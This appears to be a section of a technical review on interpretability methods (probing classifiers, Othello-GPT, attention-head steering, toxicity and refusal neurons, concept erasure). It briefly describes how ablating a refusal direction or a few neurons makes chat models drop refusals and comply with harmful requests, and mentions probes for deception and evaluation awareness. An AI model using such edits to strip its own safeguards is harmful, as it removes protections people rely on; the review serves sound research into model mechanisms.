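Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a model uses the information that probes can decode from it. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes on an encoder trained on this data still told past from present with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. For an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data, the figure was 82.9%. Much of this information came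 from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When the encoders started from random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal.

A second experiment used strings of the letters *a* and *b*, where one string counted as following from another if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random later place in half the strings, where it was irrelevant to the task. Probes detected the *c* with accuracy well above chance. They were less accurate when the encoder's vectors were smaller, which suggests that models with spare capacity keep irrelevant information. None of these encoders was a transformer, but a transformer's residual stream preserves information by default and can be thousands of numbers wide, so there is little reason to expect a large language model to discard more of the irrelevant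 information.

### Detecting a concept that is absent

Ravichander's probes detected something that was in the activations. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can also seem to detect a concept that isn't there. They trained a classifier built on RoBERTa, a transformer, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody", which they kept constant during training so that the classifier would not use it. They then trained probes for negation on several datasets in which negation and contradiction agreed in a fraction $\kappa$ of the examples.

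At $\kappa = 0.5$, where negation and contradiction are uncorrelated, the probes scored about 50%, which correctly indicated that negation was absent from the activations. Accuracy rose with $\kappa$ because the activations contained the classifier's judgement about contradiction, and a probe that detects only this judgement is right about negation in a fraction $\kappa$ of cases. The same could happen with evaluation awareness. If 90% of the test prompts are about coding and 90% of the deployment prompts are not, a probe that detects only coding scores 90%.

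Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe may use a feature correlated with the concept even when the concept itself is present and easy to read. Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples. Logistic regression without a penalty tends towards the same solution on separable data.

A small example shows why. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the activation have one coordinate for the concept and one for the correlated feature. In hard cases the activation is $(y, y)$, and in easy cases it is $(3y, -y)$. The concept coordinate alone classifies every example correctly, with a margin of 1. Equal weights on both coordinates give

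$$\frac{1+1}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{3-1}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2},$$

which is a larger margin, so training prefers them. The resulting probe has a perfect score on these data but misclassifies a new example at $(0.5y, -y)$, where the concept is fainter and the other feature disagrees with it. (The result also casts doubt on methods that use probes to remove a concept.)

Kumar and colleagues recommend looking at the minority group, the examples in which the concept and the correlated label disagree. Their spuriousness score is

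$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{minority accuracy of the probe}}{\text{minority accuracy of a clean probe}}\,\right|,$$

where the clean probe comes from data in which the correlated label never varies. A score of 0 means that the probe does as well on the minority group as the clean one. For the evaluation-awareness probe, the minority group would be the coding prompts from deployment and the test prompts about other subjects.

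### Othello, where the board is known

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board with black and white discs. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the board, but working out the colour of each disc requires calculation.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. The trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because a copy trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions 0.02%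 of the time.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% on the trained model, not much better than 26.7% on an untrained copy. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained model and about 26% on the untrained one.

To test whether the model used this board, the researchers chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed. The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the altered board, so the researchers knew the right outcome before the edit. They compared the legal moves with the same number of the model's top predictions and counted the wrong and missing ones. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards are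 a stricter test because the model cannot have learned them from its training games.

The failure of the linear probes remained puzzling until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) published *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of as black or white. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the colour labels.

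The reason is a product. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc belongs to the player about to move when

$$m = s \cdot t$$

is $+1$. If the activations carry $m$ along a direction, a linear probe can read it off. Recovering the colour requires the product $s = m \cdot t$, which a linear probe misses, as in the earlier example of matching signs, but Li's nonlinear probes could approximate. The relative labels also suit the task, because the rules are the same for both players once it is clear whose discs are whose. Some of the model's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's.

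With the right labels, the edit became simple vector addition. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer cut errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc cut them from 2.73 to 0.02. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found linear probes with up to 99.5% accuracy, and they worked even in a one-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further support from models including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

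The evidence has limits even here. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers to change the predictions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that several layers build the board and several use it, so the board is easier to read at one layer than to control from one. Late in the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board at this stage still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model has more than one way to compute its answer.

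Their untrained baseline also looks wrong, because its accuracy is only about 35%, while always answering "empty" would get 53% of the squares right. Li and colleagues' untrained baseline, about 73% with colour labels, is a safer comparison.

### Untrained networks and planted circuits

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions using the standard statistics of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for probes. A simple probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper argues that researchers should compare a finding with what the same method gives on a randomised network, not only with chance.

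The effect of training on probe results varies between studies. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that builds molecules and found that training made almost no difference to how well a probe could decode drug-likeness. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for concepts in individual coordinates of the activations, found a clear gap between trained and untrained versions of three language models.

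| Source | What the method predicts | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Liang | Part of speech, linear probe (accuracy) | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Othello squares, nonlinear probe (accuracy) | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* | Drug-likeness (probe score) | 0.581 | 0.586 |
| *The Signs Were Always There* | Concepts in Qwen 3.5-4B (AUROC) | 0.608 | 0.801 |
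| | Concepts in Gemma 3-4B (AUROC) | 0.603 | 0.763 |
| | Concepts in Mistral 7B (AUROC) | 0.679 | 0.844 |

(Hewitt and Liang's untrained network still received ELMo's trained word vectors.) The trained molecule network can build good molecules and the untrained one cannot, so the tiny gap between their probe scores shows that the probe is insensitive to what training achieved. But a large gap does not rule out a confound. Training may teach a model to represent formality as well as harm, and a probe that relies on formality would also beat the untrained baseline.

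Benchmarks with planted circuits test whether a method finds the right parts of a model. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a task. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained so that their circuits are known. ACDC, a method that searches for circuits, did substantially better on them than subnetwork probing. Subnetwork probing is a relative of probing that learns which parts of a model to keep. On 16 of these models, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that three search methods wrongly included 0.44 to 0.85 connections per model, and that missed connections made up 72% to 81% of their errors.

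These results are only indirect evidence about ordinary probes. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) gives more direct evidence, although its circuits were discovered rather than planted. In a transformer that finds formulas to fit data, probes tended to score higher on components inside the circuits, but they also scored well on components outside them, so a high score is a poor way to decide that a component belongs to the mechanism.

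### What carries over to large models

These tests justify several checks on a probe for harm or deception. Researchers should run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, and also train it on labels assigned at random to each topic, prompt template or other recurring feature of the data. They should report accuracy separately for examples where the property and its most likely confound would give different labels. These checks can expose a misleading score, but none shows that the model uses the property. The Othello experiments set a good standard for showing that, because the researchers could specify the correct output before each edit and included boards unlike any in training.

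A method's failures on small models generalize to large models more readily than its successes do. One counterexample in a small encoder is enough to show that decodable information is not necessarily used, whatever the size of the model. The InterpBench team similarly argues that a method that cannot find the circuits in the team's small models will not give faithful results on the most capable ones.

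The success with Othello depended on conditions that are rare in alignment research. The labels were exact and covered the whole board, the model had a single task, and the rules determined the correct result of every edit. No such rules determine what a chat model should write if an edit makes it regard a request as harmful. It might refuse, but so might a model that the edit merely disrupted. Training models to have known beliefs provides some of the missing answers. Even with Othello, researchers first concluded that the representation was nonlinear because they had chosen labels that seemed natural to people. If a linear probe for "deceptive" reaches only 75% accuracy, the model may lack a clear representation of deception, or it may represent a distinction different from the one in the labels.

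## Searching layers, heads and neurons with probes

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 MLP neurons. To find out which of them matter for a behaviour such as refusal, researchers often start with probes, because intervening on every part takes much more computing. They train one probe per layer or attention head and select the layers or heads with the most accurate probes, or they take the direction of a single probe and look for neurons whose weights point the same way. Both methods rank parts of the model by how well they match a label. The top-ranked parts may not be the ones that produce the behaviour, and several teams have tested whether they are.

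### Layer sweeps

A layer sweep trains a probe at each layer and plots the probes' accuracy against depth. The model may work out the property before the layer where accuracy is highest, because information stays in the residual stream until a later layer deletes it. High accuracy at layer 20 shows only that the property is available by then, and it could have been there since layer 5.

The layer where probe accuracy first rises is more informative than the layer where it peaks, but it is also ambiguous. A model might encode the presence of a weapon at layer 6, at the token that names it, and an attention head might copy this information to the last token at layer 14. A sweep over last-token activations would then show a jump at layer 14 without revealing the earlier step at layer 6. Noise can also determine which layer has the highest accuracy. With 500 test texts and an accuracy of 90%,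 the standard error is 1.3 points, so a sweep can't reliably rank layers that differ by a point, although testing every layer on the same texts helps somewhat.

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on images as well as text use visual representations even for purely verbal problems. In Chameleon-7B, they subtracted the average embedding of image tokens from that of text tokens, and removed the resulting direction from the activations while the model solved written puzzles. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on puzzles about walking directions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions by 5.6. Removing it at layer 20 made almost no difference to the walking puzzles. Probes trained to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart did not single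 out the early layers, because they scored 1.000 at all 32 layers. The puzzles use different words, such as "left" in one and "True" in the other, and a probe can detect those words at any layer.

The team then gave the probe only one number, the amount of the text-image direction in the activation. This probe also scored 1.000 at layer 5, but it averaged 0.98 over layers 7 to 15, so it would not have singled out layer 5 either. In these layers it beat random directions by at most about one and a half standard deviations, so it is a weak guide even to the general region.

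To remove the vocabulary confound, Zhang and colleagues also probed the walking puzzles alone. A program calculated where each walk ended, and the probes predicted whether that point was ahead of or behind the start. They were right 82.5% to 90.4% of the time across ten model configurations, while always giving the more common answer would score 67%. The first layer was best in eight of the ten. The paper calls it the embedding layer, but the raw embedding of the last token could not reflect earlier instructions, so this is presumably the output of the first block. One block is unlikely to have simulated the whole walk, and the probe may have relied on which direction words the puzzle contained. When the probes predicted the distance from the start instead, the late layers were best, so a researcher looking for "the spatial layer" could have placed it at either end of the model, depending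 on the label.

The same work includes a direction that strongly affects the model's performance but predicts the label poorly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text-image direction from the early layers cut accuracy on puzzles about coloured objects from 81.3% to 52.7%, and none of 100 random directions matched its effect. At layer 8, this direction separated walking puzzles from logic puzzles with 54.0% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to probes, because a direction that the model uses for spatial content need not encode which of two other tasks a prompt belongs to. A probe trained on a better label might have found the direction.

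The problem remains even when the label matches the behaviour. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, and chose the layers for detection and steering separately. The best layer for steering could come well before the best layer for detection. This is expected because each layer adds its output to a running sum. A probe at a late layer can use everything that earlier layers have added, but a change made there leaves few layers to respond to it.

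### Ranking attention heads by probe accuracy

A search over heads should be more precise, because each head's output is a separate term in the sum. The best-known example is *Inference-Time Intervention*, in which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed a method for making models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They ran 5,918 question-answer pairs, with answers labeled true or false, through LLaMA-7B, recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, and trained a linear probe on each head. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy.

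The team kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote an answer, they changed the output $z$ of each of these heads at every token to

$$z + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the normalised mean difference between true and false answers in that head, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along $\theta$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They scored the answers by multiplying a truthfulness rate by an informativeness rate, because a model that always replied "I have no comment" would be perfectly truthful. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. For Vicuna, another such version, it rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, and for LLaMA-7B itself from 30.5% to 42.3%.

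These results show that shifting the chosen heads changes the answers, but it is less clear how much the choice of heads matters. Replacing $\theta$ with random directions gave LLaMA-7B a score of only 31.2%, so the direction mattered. Shifting all the heads gave 35.4%, and choosing individual coordinates by the size of their probe weights gave 39.2%, so a limited set of whole heads worked better than either. But Li and colleagues did not test a random set of 48 heads, or a set chosen by its effect on the answers, so we can't tell whether probe accuracy is a good way to choose heads or whether many small sets would have done as well. They also trained one probe on the outputs of all heads together, and it reached 84.4%, barely more than the best single head. Most of the information a linear probe could use in the other heads was therefore already in that one.

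A follow-up, *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024), replaced the linear probes with small neural networks, on the assumption that more accurate probes would select better heads. Work from 2026 gives several reasons to doubt that assumption.

Probe accuracy can't rank heads that all score perfectly. On one task in *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for controlling models, 650 heads classified every validation example correctly. The method had to pick 48 of them, so the selection depended on how the software broke ties, and the intervention scored 0.0% on the task. Each example counted for 2.5 points of accuracy, which implies a validation set of 40. A head with a true accuracy of 95% has a 13% chance of getting all 40 right, so a perfect score doesn't show that a head is perfectly accurate. The paper suggests that the examples contained superficial cues that many heads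 encode, and recommends using harder examples and choosing heads by the effect of intervening on them.

In other cases, no head stands out. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) trained probes on all 960 heads of DeepSeek-7B-Chat to predict a measure of whether an answer is correct. No head explained more than 10% of the variance. The best 48 heads, 5% of the total, held 15.8% of the predictive signal, so intervening on them would leave most of it untouched. It took 526 heads to reach 80% of the signal.

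Steering the heads that decode best can reduce a model's accuracy. *COMPASS* (2026) steered heads that predict whether an answer to a maths problem is correct. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 40.8% to 23.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% in Qwen3-4B. The paper points out that researchers can compute a mean difference for any head, whether or not its output affects what the model writes. When the researchers instead chose heads by how much their contributions shifted next-token scores, steering improved accuracy in three models. *ChainSearch* (2026), which studies an artificial reasoning task, compared heads that separate the classes well with randomly chosen heads and found no consistent advantage for either.

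Some of the evidence is positive. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) repeated Li and colleagues' procedure on judgements about social norms. In Llama, the best head reached 78.5% probe accuracy, but the intervention brought no gain. In three other models, the intervention moved the output further towards the target, on average, than a random control did. That average covers only models that had already passed a test for positive gain, so it doesn't show how often the procedure works.

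### Comparing probe rank with measured effect

The most direct check is to rank the same heads by probe accuracy and by what happens when one removes them. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, did this for five kinds of security flaw in Python code written by Llama-3.1-8B. They collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable programs and trained probes to tell them apart. At the best layer, the probes were 71% to 87% accurate, depending on the flaw. They then set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the change in the model's preference for the safe program:

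$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(L_{-j}(\text{safe}) - L_{-j}(\text{vulnerable})\big) - \big(L(\text{safe}) - L(\text{vulnerable})\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the program, and $L_{-j}$ is the same quantity without head $j$. If $\Delta_j$ is negative, the head had been favouring safe code.

Yan and Yao measured effects only for the 256 heads with the best probes, a quarter of the total. Among these heads, probe accuracy was unrelated to effect. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and $\Delta_j$ lay between −0.072 and +0.023 for every flaw. The head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy, so a search that kept the top 48 would have missed it each time. Probes might still make a coarser distinction between useful and useless heads, but testing this would require measuring the effects of the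 remaining heads too.

They also compared the effects of adding the mean difference to heads from each ranking. Each cell below gives the percentage of programs with the flaw, then the percentage that a language-model judge considered functionally correct.

| Security flaw | No steering | Heads ranked by probe | Heads ranked by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 |
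| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 |
| Certificate validation | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 |

Steering the heads with the largest effects lowered the rate of flaws by an average of 20.8 points, compared with 8.8 for the heads with the best probes, but steering the largest-effect heads often broke the code. Yan and Yao multiply the share of correct programs by the share without the flaw, and on this measure the probe-ranked heads score higher for three of the five flaws. The table shows the best setting for each method, chosen on the test questions, so both columns are optimistic. Ranking by effect found heads with more control over security, but many of them evidently had other functions too. Yan and Yao got better results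 by also steering towards correct code, at heads ranked by their effect on correctness. For unsafe deserialisation, this reduced the rate of the flaw to 0%, with 94.1% of programs correct.

Another way to rank heads by effect, which takes less computation, is to convert each head's output directly into next-token scores, ignoring what later layers do with it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) used this ranking to choose which heads to steer in order to control which instruction a model follows when two conflict. Steering the selected heads worked much better than steering a random half of all heads. Steering the heads that the ranking left out worked even less well than the random half, and in some settings was worse than no steering at all. A gradient-based ranking that includes indirect effects performed about as well as the direct one. Probe-based searches could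 also steer the heads they reject, to test whether those heads work just as well.

### From a toxicity probe to individual neurons

There are too many neurons for an intervention on each, so researchers have looked for a shortcut. An MLP block's output is a sum with one term per neuron,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot h),$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function. The weights $k_i$ determine which inputs activate the neuron, and $v_i$ is the vector that it then adds to the residual stream. Since $v_i$ has the same dimensions as a probe direction, one can compare the two without running the model. Neurons whose $v_i$ points along a toxicity probe push the activation towards "toxic" whenever they are active. (The same comparison works for features of sparse autoencoders, which are directions learned without labels.)

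Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used this search to study how training makes a model less toxic. They studied GPT-2 medium, a small, older model with 24 layers and 98,304 MLP neurons. They trained a linear probe on its final-layer activations for 561,808 online comments, each labelled toxic or not, and the probe classified held-out comments with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 neurons whose $v_i$ were most similar to the probe direction and computed which tokens each $v_i$ makes more likely. For many of these neurons, the tokens were swear words and insults.

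Next they gave the model 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and subtracted a multiple of one vector from the final-layer activation as the model wrote. The average toxicity score, from an automated rater, fell from 0.453 to 0.245 when they subtracted the probe direction, and to 0.305 when they subtracted the $v_i$ of a single neuron. The model's ability to predict ordinary text declined slightly. These interventions take place just before the model turns its activation into token scores. The probe direction itself points towards swear words, so subtracting it lowers their scores almost directly. The experiment therefore shows that the direction controls which words come out, but it shows less about how the model came to give those words high scores.

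For comparison, Lee and colleagues reduced toxicity by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training models on preferences. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right),$$

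where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ is the squashing function from logistic regression and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred text more likely, relative to the original, than the rejected text. With 24,576 pairs of non-toxic and toxic continuations available, training brought the toxicity score down to 0.208.

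DPO had hardly changed the weights. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the vectors of the 128 neurons were intact, but the neurons were less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that small changes across many layers had shifted the residual stream away from the regions that activate these neurons. If they are right, DPO trains the model to bypass its capacity for toxic text without removing that capacity.

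The account fits the measurements, but the fact that toxicity fell along with the selected neurons' activations does not alone establish how much the lower activations reduced toxicity. The set-up is also somewhat circular. Lee and colleagues generated the toxic continuations for training by using the same probe to steer the model's text. The model was therefore trained to avoid text produced by pushing towards "toxic" as the probe defines it, which may have made the probe look more relevant to DPO than it would otherwise be.

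### How much the selected neurons explain

Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether DPO works by quietening the neurons closest to a toxicity probe's direction. They studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models, and trained a new probe for each, all with over 91% accuracy. They selected the 256 neurons closest to the probe direction. In the original model, they then set each of these neurons to its average activation after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO works this way, this change alone should make the model about as non-toxic as DPO does.

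| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 selected neurons changed | Only the four broad groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 (24% of the reduction) | 0.139 (121%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 (3%) | 0.278 (85%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 (2.5%) | 0.260 (94%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 (16.5%) | 0.138 (117%) |

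The selected neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction. The explanation held up best in GPT-2, the model for which Lee and colleagues had proposed it, and even there it left three quarters unexplained. (Scores for GPT-2 differ from the earlier ones because the rater is different.)

To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution along the probe direction $\hat{w}$ had fallen:

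$$\Delta_i = (m_i v_i - m_i' v_i') \cdot \hat{w},$$

where the primes mark values after DPO. Slightly more than half of all neurons had a positive $\Delta_i$. The researchers sorted these into four groups, according to whether $v_i$ points with or against the toxic direction and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before training. The original account covered only neurons that point towards toxicity and have positive activations. A neuron that points away from toxicity can contribute as well, because if its activation is negative, it adds toxicity, and moving the activation closer to zero removes some. Changing all four groups in the original model went beyond DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral and fell somewhat short in Llama and Gemma.

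The formula shows why the similarity search missed most of the effect. Since the vectors barely changed, a neuron's share is roughly the change in its activation times $v_i \cdot \hat{w}$. The search ranks neurons by how well $v_i$ aligns with the probe, not by how much their activations changed, and it keeps only a few. In Llama, the four groups contain 239,460 neurons, so many tiny shifts can easily outweigh larger ones in 256 neurons.

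The probe did find neurons with unusual influence on toxicity. In GPT-2, the 256 selected neurons produced 24% of the reduction and the 57,501 neurons in the four groups produced 121%, so on average a selected neuron contributed about 44 times as much as a neuron in those groups. The error was to assume that DPO worked mainly through the selected neurons.

The alternative explanation also warrants some scepticism. Yang and colleagues chose the four groups after seeing which neurons DPO had moved in the helpful direction, and left out all those it had moved the other way. That advantage makes it less surprising that they did better than DPO. Text quality also fell slightly, with a measure of word overlap with real Wikipedia sentences dropping from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2. An explanation that involves more than half of all neurons also barely localises the effect. Finally, the groups depend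 on a single probe direction. When the team used three toxic directions in GPT-2 instead, the same neuron could push towards toxicity along one and away from it along another, so the grouping no longer worked.

### "Safety neurons" and what they control

Refusal looks like a better candidate for a small set of neurons. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, searched for neurons behind it with a method that, despite its name, trains no classifier. They begin with the first token of the reply, where a model tends to commit itself: refusals often start with "I" or "Sorry" and compliant answers with "Sure" or "Here". The average score of the refusal tokens minus that of the compliant ones measures how inclined the model is to refuse. This difference defines a direction $d$ in the residual stream. The researchers run the model on a prompt $x$ and on a slightly altered version $\tilde{x}$,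 and score each neuron by

$$I_n = (d \cdot v_n)\,\big(m_n(\tilde{x}) - m_n(x)\big).$$

Unlike the search for toxic neurons, this method combines how strongly a neuron pushes towards refusal with how much its activation changes. The result is only a prediction of which neurons affect refusal, so the team tests the top neurons by removing them.

In Qwen3-4B, the search selected 50 of 350,208 neurons, all in the last seven layers. Removing them reduced the preference for refusal tokens by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new prompts. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the preference by 0.2%. By these measures, the 50 neurons appear to be the refusal mechanism.

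Across 520 harmful requests, removing the neurons changed the format of the full response in 80% of cases, most often from a stock refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Only three responses complied, all with disclaimers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control which form a refusal takes, and that the model's reluctance to help has other sources, which survived the removal of 500 neurons. In one of their smaller tests, however, they judged responses by the first 60 tokens and counted 12 of 14 refusals as turning into compliance. The two results would agree if they counted any reply without the stock refusal as compliance. The discrepancy still shows how much the conclusion depends on how responses are classified, and researchers who measured only the first token would have concluded that 50 neurons control safety.

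The results also vary between models. Removing 50 neurons reduced the preference for refusal tokens by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but did not reduce it in Gemma-2-9B. Liu and colleagues cite work by Zhou and others that traced safety behaviour in Llama-2 to particular attention heads, and regard it as complementary to their own. One model may therefore have neurons that can fairly be called "safety neurons" while another has none.

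A high score from this method does not guarantee an effect either. The team searched for neurons behind eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B, including sycophancy, arithmetic, factual recall and the choice between English and Chinese. Removing the 50 high-scoring neurons found for each behaviour had a large effect on refusal and sycophancy and none on the other six. A ranking that takes the model's output into account therefore still needs an intervention to confirm it, as a ranking based on probes does.

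### Whether different searches find the same parts

If refusal had one clear location, different searches should agree on it. Liu and colleagues tested this for their 50 refusal neurons. When they split the prompts randomly in half, the two resulting lists shared 47 neurons. When they reduced the set of compliant opening words from five to two, 78% to 86% of the neurons stayed on the list. But when they switched to an entirely different refusal word, only 30% did, so most of the "refusal neurons" were specific to one way of beginning a refusal. An overlap of 30% is still far above chance, since two random lists of 50 from 350,208 neurons would almost never share one. Compared with gradient-based rankings, their ranking selected neurons with larger effects in Qwen3-4B but smaller effects in Llama.

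Repeating one method on similar prompts easily produces stable results. This stability shows that the list of components isn't due to a chance choice of prompts. Finding the same components under different definitions of the behaviour would be better evidence that they are tied to the behaviour itself.

Measured overlap between models' mechanisms can also be an artefact of the comparison. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to predict steps in formal proofs and extracted the parts each model needs for the task. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. The two models seemed to share much of their mechanism when compared by their ten highest-scoring attention heads. However, many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties the same way each time. When Sheng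 and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. The overlap was also low, and sometimes close to a random baseline, when they compared groups of connections instead of heads.

A fixed rule for breaking ties can make two models' lists of top heads agree. Suppose the same 100 heads tie for first place in both models and each list has room for ten. The lists are identical if the software always takes the lowest-numbered heads, but share only one head on average if it chooses at random. In *RealControlBench*, 650 heads had perfect probes, so two random selections of 48 would share only about three or four heads, and a paper would have no basis for reporting one selection rather than the other as the heads responsible for the behaviour. Sheng and Fu recommend that papers state which parts they extracted, by what rule, and how they compared them.

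## Removing what a probe reads

Removal experiments test whether a behaviour depends on the information that a probe detects. To interpret the result, researchers have to know that they removed all of that information and little else, and both are hard to establish.

### Deleting a direction

For a vector $u$ of length 1 along a probe direction or a mean difference, the removal formula given earlier becomes

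$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u.$$

Every activation now has the same amount of $u$, namely zero, and nothing at right angles to $u$ has changed.

Zero may be an unusual value, however. Suppose harmful requests average 7 along $u$ and harmless ones average 5. Setting both to zero removes the difference between them, but it also moves the harmless requests 5 units away from the harmful ones, which is two and a half times the original gap. If refusals then fall, the cause may be that push and not the lost difference. Setting every activation to the overall average avoids this:

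$$h' = h - \big(u \cdot (h - \mu)\big)\,u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. With equal numbers of both kinds of request, each activation ends up at 6.

If researchers project a probe's direction out of the activations at only one layer and token, later layers can write it again, and attention heads can bring it in from other tokens. To prevent this, researchers can apply the projection at every layer and token. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction in this way made chat models comply with most harmful requests.

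### Erasing a property

Deleting the direction of an accurate probe may leave the property decodable. The earlier example had one coordinate with harm and formality, $h_1 = y + n + e_1$, and one with formality alone, $h_2 = n + e_2$. The best probe was almost exactly $h_1 - h_2$, with an AUROC of 1.00. Projecting its direction out replaces both coordinates with nearly the same mixture,

$$\frac{h_1 + h_2}{2} = \frac{y}{2} + n + \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2}.$$

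The old probe now gives roughly the same score to every request. But the mixture still contains $y$, and a new probe trained on it reaches an AUROC of 0.76.

*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) deals with this by training a linear probe, projecting out the directions the probe uses, and repeating on what remains until a new probe does no better than always giving the most common label. In the example, the second round would remove the only direction left, so INLP would erase formality along with harm.

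*LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs only one step. For a label with two values, a linear probe trained with a standard loss learns nothing useful exactly when both classes have the same average activation. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. With $\delta$ for the mean difference and $\Sigma_h$ for the covariance of all the activations, the edit is

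$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma_h^{-1}\delta.$$

Here $w$ is the filter and $\delta$ the pattern from the earlier discussion of brain recordings. The filter measures how much of the property an activation contains, and the edit subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the example, the edit changes $h_1$ to $0.99\,h_2$ and leaves $h_2$ unchanged, which removes harm but keeps formality in both coordinates. Projecting out the mean difference would also make the class averages equal, but it would set $h_1$ to zero and remove the formality there.

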